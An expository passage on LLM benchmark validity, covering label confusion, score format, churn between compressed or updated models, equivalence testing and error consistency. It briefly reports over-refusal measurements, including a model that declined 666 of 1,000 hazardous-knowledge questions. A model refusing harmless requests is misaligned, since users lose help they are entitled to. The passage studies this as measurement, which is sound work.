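A benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still measure the trait it is named after. Models that know more about the world probably also know more about moral norms, so ETHICS may measure moral knowledge quite well while adding little information to a capability score. Ren and colleagues accept that a real safety trait can improve with capability, and suggest that safety researchers work on the traits that don't. They also point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

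### Capability labels that are hard to tell apart

Desai and colleagues asked the same question about capability and safety labels together. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The models whose size is public have between 0.5 billion and 685 billion parameters. Because benchmark makers describe similar traits in different words, the researchers grouped related benchmarks under four capability labels (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and seven safety labels, including bias, refusal and privacy.

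They then dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. On four, the best models scored barely higher than the median model. On the other four, scores depended too much on the format of the answer. One of these was bAbI, where the instructions were to reply with a single word, although the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 items was a two-step route such as "west north". On those items, 47 of the models scored zero.

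A comparison of the remaining 48 benchmarks tested whether two with the same label rank models more similarly than two with different labels. For capability benchmarks other than summarisation, the average difference in agreement between same-label and different-label pairs was zero to two decimal places. A reasoning benchmark's rankings matched those of a knowledge benchmark about as closely as those of another reasoning benchmark.

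A second test used the marks on single items, which were available as right or wrong for 37 benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, A and B, the researchers hid a fifth of the marks and predicted them in two ways, using the S-shaped curve σ from item response theory:

one shared trait: P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

two separate traits: P(correct) = σ(θ_A − b) on benchmark A, and σ(θ_B − b) on benchmark B

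As before, θ is the model's level and b is the item's difficulty. Prediction accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, adding a second trait should hardly improve the predictions.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from a second trait |
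|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

The second trait helped slightly less when one benchmark tested knowledge and the other reasoning than when both tested reasoning. The labels "knowledge" and "reasoning" therefore do little to distinguish the tests.

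The general factor is the obvious explanation, and Desai and colleagues did not remove it before comparing labels. Because the models varied so much in size, the general factor could hide real differences between reasoning and knowledge. Splitting the models by release date gave the same result in both halves, but each half still included both small and large models.

Distinct traits can also be closely related. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that a capability label needs a theory of how that capability relates to others. Reasoning should correlate with working memory, for example, but not with social intelligence. Without such a theory, a high correlation between reasoning and knowledge scores could mean either that the tests fail to separate the two traits or that the traits themselves are correlated.

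### Safety benchmarks that share a label but disagree

The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower for safety benchmarks than for capability benchmarks. Correlations among benchmarks for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content were often close to zero or negative. The gap between safety and capability benchmarks was larger among newer models (0.38) than among older ones (0.21), so weak early models don't explain it.

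Desai and colleagues caution against concluding that these benchmarks are badly made, because a safety concept may have several real dimensions. They compare this to the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not correlate. A model could treat men and women equally when assessing loan applications but rely on stereotypes when writing stories. Two good tests of bias would then give different results, and their average would describe neither behaviour well.

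Noise may also contribute. If two tests have reliabilities R₁ and R₂, the shares of their variance that do not come from measurement error, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

Two tests of the same trait would correlate at only 0.5 if each had a reliability of 0.5. Reliability is low when models hardly differ on a test, which is one reason to drop benchmarks that barely separate them. But noise only pulls correlations towards zero, so it can't account for clearly negative ones.

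Refusal and over-refusal are an exception to the general confusion of labels. Refusal benchmarks test whether models turn down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether they answer harmless ones. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42. Three of the test sets use the same format and judge for both kinds of score, so a shared method does not always make scores agree.

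The gain of 0.062 could reflect one trait rather than two. A single readiness to refuse would raise one score and lower the other, and the shared-trait formula cannot represent that inverse relationship unless one set of marks is reversed first. Either way, a buyer needs both scores, because a model that refuses everything would get full marks for refusal.

### The effect of score format

Campbell and Fiske's warning that scores can agree because they share a method also applies to benchmarks. Desai and colleagues compared the correlation between gender-bias and racial-bias scores from the same benchmark with the correlation between gender-bias scores from different benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.72 higher for scores from the same benchmark, which share a design. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias as such, one would expect the gender-bias scores to correlate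 more strongly with each other.

The researchers then predicted the correlation between each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks from whether the two share a concept and whether they share a score format. The formats were multiple choice, short answers that must match a key, and free replies marked by a language model. Shared format was about twice as strong a predictor as shared concept, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138. When the researchers reduced the formats to two, replies marked by a language model and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

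Format and concept overlap heavily in these data, which makes the second pair of figures look more dramatic than it should. All but one of the refusal benchmarks used a language model as judge, and no benchmark in the other two groups did, so splitting the benchmarks by judge is almost the same as splitting refusal from capability. Reasoning and comprehension benchmarks also count as having the same format in this version, so their high correlations with each other add to the apparent effect of format. A cleaner test would put the same refusal questions in several formats.

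The one exception is a multiple-choice refusal test from the SG-Bench collection. Its rankings were closer to those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those of the judged refusal tests, and correlated at about 0.5 with those of two reasoning benchmarks. This could be an effect of format, but the task also differs, since the model has to recognise the safer of two options rather than respond to a harmful request. Assuming separate traits for this test and the two reasoning benchmarks predicted results on single items noticeably better than assuming a shared one, so the test does not simply measure reasoning.

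The formula for the score can have a similar effect. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of *calibration*, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. On MMLU, a measure called the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, and root-mean-square calibration error at only 0.20. The reason is that the Brier score has two parts. If a model is right a share p of the time when its confidence is c, then for right-or-wrong predictions

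Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Only part of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose one model assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, while another assigns 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. Lower scores are better, so the second model seems better calibrated when it is only more accurate.

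### Two bias benchmarks under closer inspection

BBQ is a widely used bias benchmark. In one item, the only information given is that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The right answer is that this can't be determined. A model might choose John because it relies on a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

Desai and colleagues tested whether BBQ accuracy is more closely related to bias or to reasoning. They took its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring the sign, and subtracted its average correlation with other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23, so BBQ accuracy is more closely related to reasoning. As a check, they ran the same test on the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench, which clearly fitted its own label better than any capability label.

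Part of the explanation may be that their accuracy figure averages BBQ's ambiguous questions with others, included for comparison, in which the passage does give the answer. Ren and colleagues found that scores on these other questions correlate with general capability at 0.77, while scores on the ambiguous questions correlate at −0.37. A combined accuracy can therefore rise because a model reads better, even if it relies on stereotypes as much as before. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers more often report accuracy. BBQ was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6.

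Scores on the fairness test in another collection, DecodingTrust, were more closely related to knowledge than to bias. The test has a model use details such as age, education, race and gender to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then compares the predictions across groups. A model with more knowledge of real income inequality may predict larger gaps and get a worse fairness score, which would explain why the scores correlate negatively with knowledge benchmarks. Whether such a model is biased depends on what one means by bias.

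### Several abilities in one score

Correlations between benchmarks can't show which abilities a single benchmark requires. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, looked for these inside the models. They wrote definitions of ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning and recall of facts, and had a language model generate 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. They used these questions to find the parameters most important to each ability, set about 1% of the parameters in certain layers to zero, and measured the damage on ten ordinary benchmarks:

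impact = (score before − score after)/(score before − chance score)

If a model drops from 75% to 50% on a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%, the impact is 25/50 = 0.5, meaning it has lost half of its advantage over guessing. Every benchmark depended on more than one ability. For Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K depended most on factual recall and on understanding how things in a passage relate, and only moderately on quantitative reasoning.

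These profiles are rough. Kim and colleagues tested three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Parameters that matter for factual recall may also have other functions. Since all the diagnostic questions were multiple choice, some parameters may matter more for answering that type of question than for the named ability.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rate 16,108 benchmark items on 18 scales, most of them for how much of an ability or kind of knowledge an item demands. A benchmark is *specific* if its items demand only the trait it is meant to measure, and *sensitive* if they cover a range of levels of that trait. Many common benchmarks failed to meet at least one of these conditions. Perfect specificity is hard to achieve, since any maths problem in words also requires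 reading, but the ratings at least show what else a score depends on.

Some items are difficult for reasons unrelated to any ability. Zhou and colleagues give the example of ten easy additions combined into one item that counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each addition right 95% of the time would pass only about 60% of such items (0.95¹⁰), so its score would greatly understate its ability to add.

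### Repaired benchmarks and new tasks

If flawed questions caused these problems, better questions should produce more useful scores. Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* with four common-sense benchmarks: WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and Physical IQA. Each already had a repaired version that either left out bad items or reworded the questions. They ran 23 open models on both versions of each benchmark and on eight other language tasks that should require common sense.

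Three of the four repaired versions ranked the models much as the originals had. The exception was WinoWhat, a reworded version of WinoGrande, which was no better a predictor than the original. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.35 with scores on a task about people's false beliefs, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande. No repair reliably improved predictions across the eight tasks.

The researchers also predicted each model family's results from the other five families. They started with model size and scores on three tests unrelated to common sense, then added the commonsense scores. The table gives R² for accuracy, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Macro-F1 is an alternative to accuracy that gives each answer category equal weight.

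| Task | Items | Prediction with commonsense scores |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 192 | R² = 0.48 |
| Physical plausibility of stories (TRIP) | 100 | R² = 0.45 |
| Presupposition | 201 | R² = 0.24 |
| Time in dialogues (TimeDial) | 60 | Better than the average for accuracy only |
| Implicature | 121 | Better than the average for macro-F1 only |
| Indirect requests | 64 | Better than the average for macro-F1 only |
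| Sarcasm | 100 | Worse than the average |
| Social and emotional inference (CEI) | 31 | Worse than the average |

Commonsense scores thus help predict performance on some new tasks but not others. The benchmarks' labels did not indicate which tasks their scores would predict. Across all the tasks, benchmarks were slightly worse at predicting tasks from their own domain, such as social or physical reasoning, than tasks from other domains. The best models on a benchmark were often not the best on a task, and models moved by an average of six places between the two rankings.

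The models were small and old by current standards, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and included the OPT and Pythia families from 2022 and 2023. Separating common sense from general ability is also hard with only 23 models, and no correlation stayed significant after the researchers controlled for size, family and the three other tests. The smallest task had only 31 items, which gives a margin of error of about ±18 points for a model at 50% accuracy, so scores on it would be hard to predict even with a perfect benchmark. Every test scored models using the probabilities they assigned to the answer options, a method that Hua and colleagues found could make rankings unstable.

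A commonsense benchmark that helps predict how models handle false beliefs may still not measure common sense in general. Zhu's structural and predictive tests also gave different results for benchmarks of practical work.

### What the labels mean for a score vector

Suppose a vector has entries for reasoning, knowledge, bias and refusal, and the bias entry is BBQ accuracy. The first three entries may then largely measure the same trait, general capability. If two models differ by 10 points on every entry, the squared distance between them is 400, and 300 of it comes from those three entries.

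Test format can also create distance between models with the same abilities. If four entries come from multiple-choice tests, and one model scores 5 points higher on each because it handles that format better, the two models are √(4 × 5²) = 10 points apart. Adding more multiple-choice tests would increase this distance and make it look better supported.

When an entry mixes traits, very different models can get the same score. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions. A model that refuses that many and gets 90% of the rest right scores 30%, the same as a model that answers everything and does little better than guessing. The distance between the two on this entry is zero, despite the large difference in their knowledge of the subject.

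Analysts can avoid some of this by naming each entry after its task and scoring method, such as "BBQ accuracy, ambiguous questions, multiple choice" instead of "bias". Refusals and wrong answers should be separate entries, as should the two kinds of BBQ question. Before averaging benchmarks under one label, analysts should check that their scores agree with each other more than with scores from benchmarks outside the group. Desai and colleagues have released their item-level results, so the maker of a new benchmark can do this with fairly little effort by running it on some of the same models.

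## Equal scores with different answers

Two models can get the same score on a sound benchmark by getting different items right. The total scores don't show which items each model got right, so an analyst needs both models' results on individual items to compare them.

### Net difference and churn

Suppose Ash and Cedar take a maths benchmark of 200 items. Ash gets 160 right (80%) and Cedar 156 (78%). Each item belongs in one of four cells:

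| | Cedar right | Cedar wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash right | 142 | 18 | 160 |
| Ash wrong | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

Let b be the share of items that only Ash gets right and c the share that only Cedar gets right. Then

net difference = b − c

churn = b + c

The *net difference* is 18 − 14 = 4 items, or 2 points, and the *churn* is 18 + 14 = 32 items, or 16%. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, affect neither number.

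If the accountancy firm only cares how many tasks the model gets right, it needs only the net difference and can ignore churn. But if its staff have learned which of Ash's answers to check, the 18 new failures matter even though 14 new successes nearly offset them. Researchers who study model updates call these failures *negative flips*. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of items the old model got right. Here it is 18/160, or 11%.

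### How much agreement two scores allow

Two models agree in correctness on an item if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is 1 − churn. Let p₁ and p₂ be their accuracies and a the share of items that both get right. Then b = p₁ − a and c = p₂ − a, so

churn = p₁ + p₂ − 2a

Churn is lowest when a is as large as possible. Since a can't exceed the weaker model's accuracy, churn is at least |p₁ − p₂|. It is highest when a is as small as possible. If the accuracies add up to 1 or less, a can be 0, and churn can reach p₁ + p₂. If they add up to more than 1, the right answers must overlap on at least p₁ + p₂ − 1 of the items, so churn is at most 2 − p₁ − p₂. Subtracting these limits from 1 gives

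|p₁ + p₂ − 1| ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |p₁ − p₂|

Ash and Cedar could therefore agree on anything from 58% to 98% of the items. For two models with equal accuracy, the limits are:

| Accuracy of both models | Lowest agreement | Agreement if mistakes are unrelated | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 60% | 68% | 100% |
| 95% | 90% | 90.5% | 100% |

Two models that each score 95% agree on at least 90% of items even if they never make the same mistake, which is why measures of error consistency correct for accuracy.

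Real pairs of models tend to fall between unrelated mistakes and full agreement. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs. On most benchmarks, the item-by-item difference between two models with similar scores had a variance close to p(1 − p), where p is their accuracy. When the scores are equal, this variance is the churn, the share of items that exactly one of the models gets right. Two models at 80% therefore typically have a churn of about 16%, compared with 32% if their mistakes were unrelated.

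Two models that get the same questions right and wrong can also be less alike than they seem, because they may give different wrong answers or reach the same right answer in different ways. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (Rai, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) reports that two sizes of Llama 2 scored 89.0% and 89.1% at recognising paraphrased questions. But across the Llama 2 family, models of different sizes generally relied on different words in the input, and they differed in how closely their confidence matched their accuracy.

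### Churn in compressed models

Compression is a good test of whether equal scores mean equal behaviour, because it is meant to produce a smaller copy of a model. The usual method, *quantisation*, stores the model's parameters with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. Developers typically report that this hardly changes benchmark scores.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced churn as a measure for compressed models, calling it *flips*. They tried six quantisation schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. Only one scheme, a mild 8-bit one, produced almost no flips. On multiple-choice tests, also counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the figures by 19% to 43%.

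Rounding errors correct nearly as many answers as they spoil, even though a four-option question has three wrong answers and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. On MMLU, this gap averaged 0.76 when Llama 2 70B was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. A wrong answer that changes also becomes right more than a third of the time, because the remaining options are not equally likely.

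They also had GPT-4 grade the models' replies in 80 short conversations, and models with many flips did significantly worse. So they treat flips as a warning sign of damage that accuracy doesn't show, but they accept that accuracy may be enough when the benchmark closely matches the intended use.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, reject churn as a test for damage. Two 8-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B had nearly the same churn, 8.7% and 9.0%. The first lost no accuracy, but the second lost 0.8 points over 25,282 items, more than chance could plausibly explain. This suggests that churn measures how far a copy departs from the original, while the net change in accuracy better indicates whether it has become worse at the benchmark.

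Singh gathered the largest collection of such comparisons from published item-level results. It contains 1,707 pairings, each comparing a compressed model with its original on one task. The median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median net difference of 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of these they still differed on some items. The median churn across all 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right on a test of 198 items.

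The ratio of five depends partly on the size of the tests. If 24 of 200 items change, and each change is as likely to help as to hurt, the net difference will typically be about 4 items, so churn will be about six times as large. On a larger test with the same percentage of churn, the net difference would be a smaller percentage of the items, so the ratio would be higher. The amount of churn is more informative than the ratio, and it has fallen, from a median of 13.7% for volunteers' compressed versions of 2023 models to 4.8% for one company's versions of Llama 3.1.

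### Two compressed versions of one model

Singh compared GPTQ and AWQ, two popular methods for compressing a model to 4 bits. Both run a small sample of text, called a calibration sample, through the model to decide how to compress its parameters. Singh used the same five calibration samples for both methods, each with 128 passages from a collection of web pages.

On 1,000 GSM8K items, the GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 74.28% and the AWQ version 73.70%. Only the GPTQ version was right on 9.12% of items, and only the AWQ version on 8.54%:

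net difference = 9.12 − 8.54 = 0.58 points

churn = 9.12 + 8.54 = 17.66%

Churn was 30 times the net difference here, the highest ratio among the eight combinations of four models and two benchmarks, GSM8K and MMLU. The median ratio was 12.7.

In five of the eight cells, changing only the calibration sample reversed the ranking of the two methods. Such reversals are expected when two methods are almost equally good. If each sample were equally likely to favour either method, all five would favour the same one only once in 16 times. One compression run per method is therefore too few to choose between methods this close, but the reversals do not show that calibration samples have large effects. Averages over the five samples were steadier, and in six of the eight cells their order held in more than 95% of resampling tests. The ranking never reversed in the cell with the widest gap, 9.7 points.

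### Why finding no difference does not show equivalence

If a test is small enough, almost any difference between two models will be statistically insignificant. A small, insignificant difference therefore doesn't prove that the models are equivalent, although developers often treat it as proof.

The standard test for comparing two models on the same items is *McNemar's test*, which Kübler and colleagues adapted for language models. It uses only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that gets such an item right. Ash was right on 18 of these items and Cedar on 14, an ordinary result for 32 tosses of a fair coin, so the test finds no significant difference.

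The standard error shows how little this proves. Score each item +1 if only Ash is right, −1 if only Cedar is right and 0 otherwise. The square of this score is 1 on every item where the models differ, so its average is the churn. If the models are equally good, the average score is 0 and the variance equals the churn:

standard error of the net difference = √(churn/n)

With 16% churn and 200 items, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points. Cedar scored 2 points lower, so the 95% interval runs from 7.5 points worse to 3.5 points better. The firm has no evidence of a difference, but it can't rule out a large one. Even a tiny difference can be detectable on a big enough test. Kübler and colleagues found that a 0.3-point drop in a 70-billion-parameter model was significant on about 20,000 items.

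To show equivalence, the firm must first declare a margin m, the largest difference it would consider unimportant. It then runs *two one-sided tests*. One must reject the possibility that Cedar is worse than Ash by m or more, and the other that it is better by m or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the 90% interval for the difference lies between −m and +m. Here that interval runs from about −2.7 to +6.7 points, so the firm can't show equivalence at a margin of 2 points.

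Singh calculates the number of items needed by requiring the margin to be 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors wide. The first number sets the 5% level, and the second is meant to give an 80% chance of passing when the models are equally good. Putting in the standard error and solving for n gives

n = churn × ((1.645 + 0.842)/m)²

For GPTQ and AWQ on GSM8K, with a churn of 0.1766 and a margin of 0.02, this comes to 2,730 items, but the experiment had 1,000.

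Even 2,730 items are too few for an 80% chance that both tests succeed. The formula gives each test an 80% chance, but for two equally good models, both succeed only about 60% of the time. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 raises the chance of both succeeding to 80% and the requirement to about 3,780 items. Halving the margin to 1 point would quadruple either item count. If the models really differ slightly, the requirement rises further, because less of the margin is left.

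The number of items required depends on churn rather than difficulty. At the churn levels in the published comparisons, Singh's formula gives 2,164 items for MMLU but only 749 for GPQA, although GPQA is harder. Even 749 is nearly four times the number of items in GPQA Diamond. Comparing the models item by item still requires far fewer items than treating their scores as independent, which would raise the MMLU requirement to 7,727.

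Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original. None came with a margin declared in advance, or with the item-level results for the relevant tasks that outsiders would need to check it. Five included too little information to assess. For the other 11, Singh estimated churn from the collected comparisons. Ten had enough items for a margin of 2 points by the formula above. For the eleventh, the answer depended on the churn estimate.

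### Churn between two runs of the same model

Some churn would occur even if the model hadn't changed. Suppose a model gets item i right with probability pᵢ. The probability that one of two runs gets the item right and the other gets it wrong is 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The model's *self-churn* is the average of this probability over all items. If Ash always gets the same 70% of items right, always gets another 10% wrong and has an even chance on the other 20%, it scores 80% on average and has a self-churn of 10%.

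If a second model gets item i right with probability qᵢ, the expected churn between one run of each is

average of pᵢ(1 − qᵢ) + qᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

which can be rearranged as

churn = ½(self-churn of first + self-churn of second) + average of (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The first part is randomness, and the second is the real difference between the models. If Ash and Cedar both have a self-churn of 10%, only 6 points of their 16% churn come from a real difference between them. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) makes the same kind of subtraction for a system that uses a collection of documents to answer questions, and calls the remainder excess churn.

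Wang's measurements suggest that random variation in answers often causes more of the churn between models with nearly equal scores than real differences do. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error from real differences was typically less than half that from random variation. Variance is the square of standard error, so real differences typically accounted for less than a fifth of the total variance, and therefore of the churn. The balance depends on the temperature, which controls this randomness. On the coding test CRUXEval, randomness dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and real differences at 0.2.

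As the repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified showed, results vary even at temperature 0. One reason is that computers round numbers at every step, and the order of the calculations depends on the hardware and on which other requests they are processing. Three sets of researchers measured the resulting churn. Kübler and colleagues reran Llama 3.1 8B on six ordinary benchmarks. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models ten times each on 150 tasks that require the right call to a software tool. *WatchPoint* (2026) compares the first attempts of two coding models on web development tasks:

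| Source | What changed between runs | Items with a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Kübler and colleagues | Nothing | 1.3% |
| Kübler and colleagues | Hardware or the software running the model | 2.4–2.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | Nothing | 0.7–2.7% at least once in ten runs |
| *WatchPoint* | Nothing, with the model M2.7 | 11.5% |
| *WatchPoint* | Nothing, with the model GLM-5 | 12.7% |

At temperature 0, rerunning a model changes few results on short tasks but many on long ones. On Kübler and colleagues' benchmarks, 4-bit compression of the same Llama model changed 12.6% of items, about ten times as many as a plain rerun did. A churn of 12% between two models in web development could come entirely from rerunning.

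Rewording the prompt also causes churn. Chen and colleagues report that the spread from rewording was 11 to 58 times the spread from rerunning, but they compare the spread of single-item marks with that of whole-test scores. Converted to churn, their figures show that rewording changed 0.3% to 4.4% of items.

Kübler and colleagues also ran the original Llama model ten times on MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.3, which changed about 20% of items each time. The 4-bit version, run at temperature 0, also changed about 20%. The original model had sometimes got about 86% of those items right and sometimes wrong. Compression churn therefore mostly affected answers that were already unsteady, though compression also lowered accuracy overall.

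An agent's results can vary widely between attempts at the same task. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% every time, so on about 42% of tasks it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this with an outcome consistency score, the average of (2pᵢ − 1)². The score equals 1 minus twice the self-churn, so a self-churn of 10% gives a consistency of 0.8. Across 15 models on two benchmarks, they found that large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in overall reliability, which includes consistency.

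### Churn between successive versions

When a company replaces a model with a new version, its customers often have to switch. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared small models before and after such updates, with ten attempts at each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro items. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, but Qwen 3 did reliably better on 15.3% of items and reliably worse on 12.7%. The median change in pass rate on these items was 90 percentage points. Qwen 3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law.

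From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Cacioli puts the reliable churn at 21%, although some of the paper's counts imply 30%. The result is weaker whichever figure is right, because the method counts a shift of two answers in ten as reliable, and chance easily produces such a shift on an item that a model gets right half the time.

Xu and Wu (2026) used a much stricter method in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* to compare three OpenAI models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran each model 50 times on 900 items covering graduate-level knowledge (SuperGPQA), olympiad maths (Omni-MATH hard) and following instructions (IFBench). They counted an item as changed only if its pass rate moved by at least 20 points and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of items. When they shuffled the version labels to simulate no real change, the method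 flagged almost no items.

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Net change in points | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
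| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

After every upgrade, including the direct move from GPT-5.4 to Sol, the newer model did reliably better on some items and reliably worse on others. Such changes are probably more common here than on a typical benchmark, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models' results were mixed. They excluded GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro because the models got most of those items consistently right or consistently wrong.

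Some of the change was in format rather than ability. Sol's IFBench score fell by 3.9 points, but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored small formatting differences. The drop would still matter to a customer whose software needs the exact format.

Most customers can't run every item 50 times, so Xu and Wu also compared one randomly chosen answer per item from each model. Across the nine combinations of upgrade and benchmark, these single answers went from right to wrong in 175 cases. Only 87 of these were reliable declines, and the comparison missed another 115 reliable declines.

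## Measuring whether models make the same mistakes

Ash and Cedar have a churn of 16% on the 200-item maths benchmark, so they are both right or both wrong on the other 84% of items. Measuring whether two models make the same mistakes requires subtracting the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce.

### Agreement beyond what accuracy produces

If two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ make unrelated mistakes, they are both right on a share p₁p₂ of items and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Adding these gives

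expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

*Error consistency* is the agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most there could be:

error consistency = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected)

It is 1 if the models fail on exactly the same items, 0 if their mistakes are unrelated, and negative if they overlap less than chance would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced it in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people. Here are two pairs of models:

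| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of both models | 90% | 70% |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 80% |
| Expected agreement | 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% | 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% |
| Error consistency | 0.08/0.18 = 0.44 | 0.22/0.42 = 0.52 |

The second pair agrees on fewer items but is the more alike. Ash and Cedar, with an expected agreement of 66.8%, also score 0.52.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that the numerator of error consistency is twice the covariance between the two models' marks. If the models are equally accurate, error consistency equals the ordinary correlation between their marks, which some researchers report instead.

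Two models often cannot reach an error consistency of 1. Ash has a self-churn of 10%, so two runs of Ash agree on 90% of items and have an error consistency of only (0.90 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.69. Cedar's 0.52 is therefore closer to the practical maximum than a comparison with 1 suggests. Unequal accuracy also lowers the maximum. A model at 90% and one at 60% can agree on at most 70% of items, so their error consistency cannot exceed 0.29, even if the stronger model fails only where the weaker one does.

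### Telling one wrong answer from another

Error consistency uses only right and wrong marks, so two models that choose different wrong options count as agreeing. It also ignores the probabilities that models assign to the options. On a two-option item, a model that assigns 49% and 51% counts as disagreeing with one that assigns 51% and 49%, although the two barely differ.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA that deals with both problems. It keeps the formula for error consistency but changes the two quantities in it:

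observed = average over items of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

expected = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the models give to option o, m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities they give to the right option, and k is the number of options. The observed part is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The expected part assumes that a model, when wrong, is equally likely to choose any wrong option.

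In the 70% pair above, both models are right on 60% of items and both wrong on 20%. If every item has four options and each model puts all its probability on one of them, the expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 52%. CAPA then depends on what happens when both are wrong:

| When both models are wrong, they choose | Observed agreement | CAPA | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same option | 80% | 0.58 | 0.52 |
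| The same option a third of the time | 67% | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Never the same option | 60% | 0.17 | 0.52 |

One drawback of using probabilities is that an unsure model doesn't count as fully similar to itself. If a model gives 60% probability to the right answer on every two-option item, its observed agreement with an identical copy is 0.36 + 0.16 = 52%. The expected agreement is also 52%, so CAPA is 0. CAPA can therefore rise just because models become more confident. But Goel and colleagues found the same main trends with other measures, so confidence is unlikely to explain all of their results.

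### How often models share a wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure. They took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two wrong answers were the same:

| Source | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong options were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
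| Open LLM Leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

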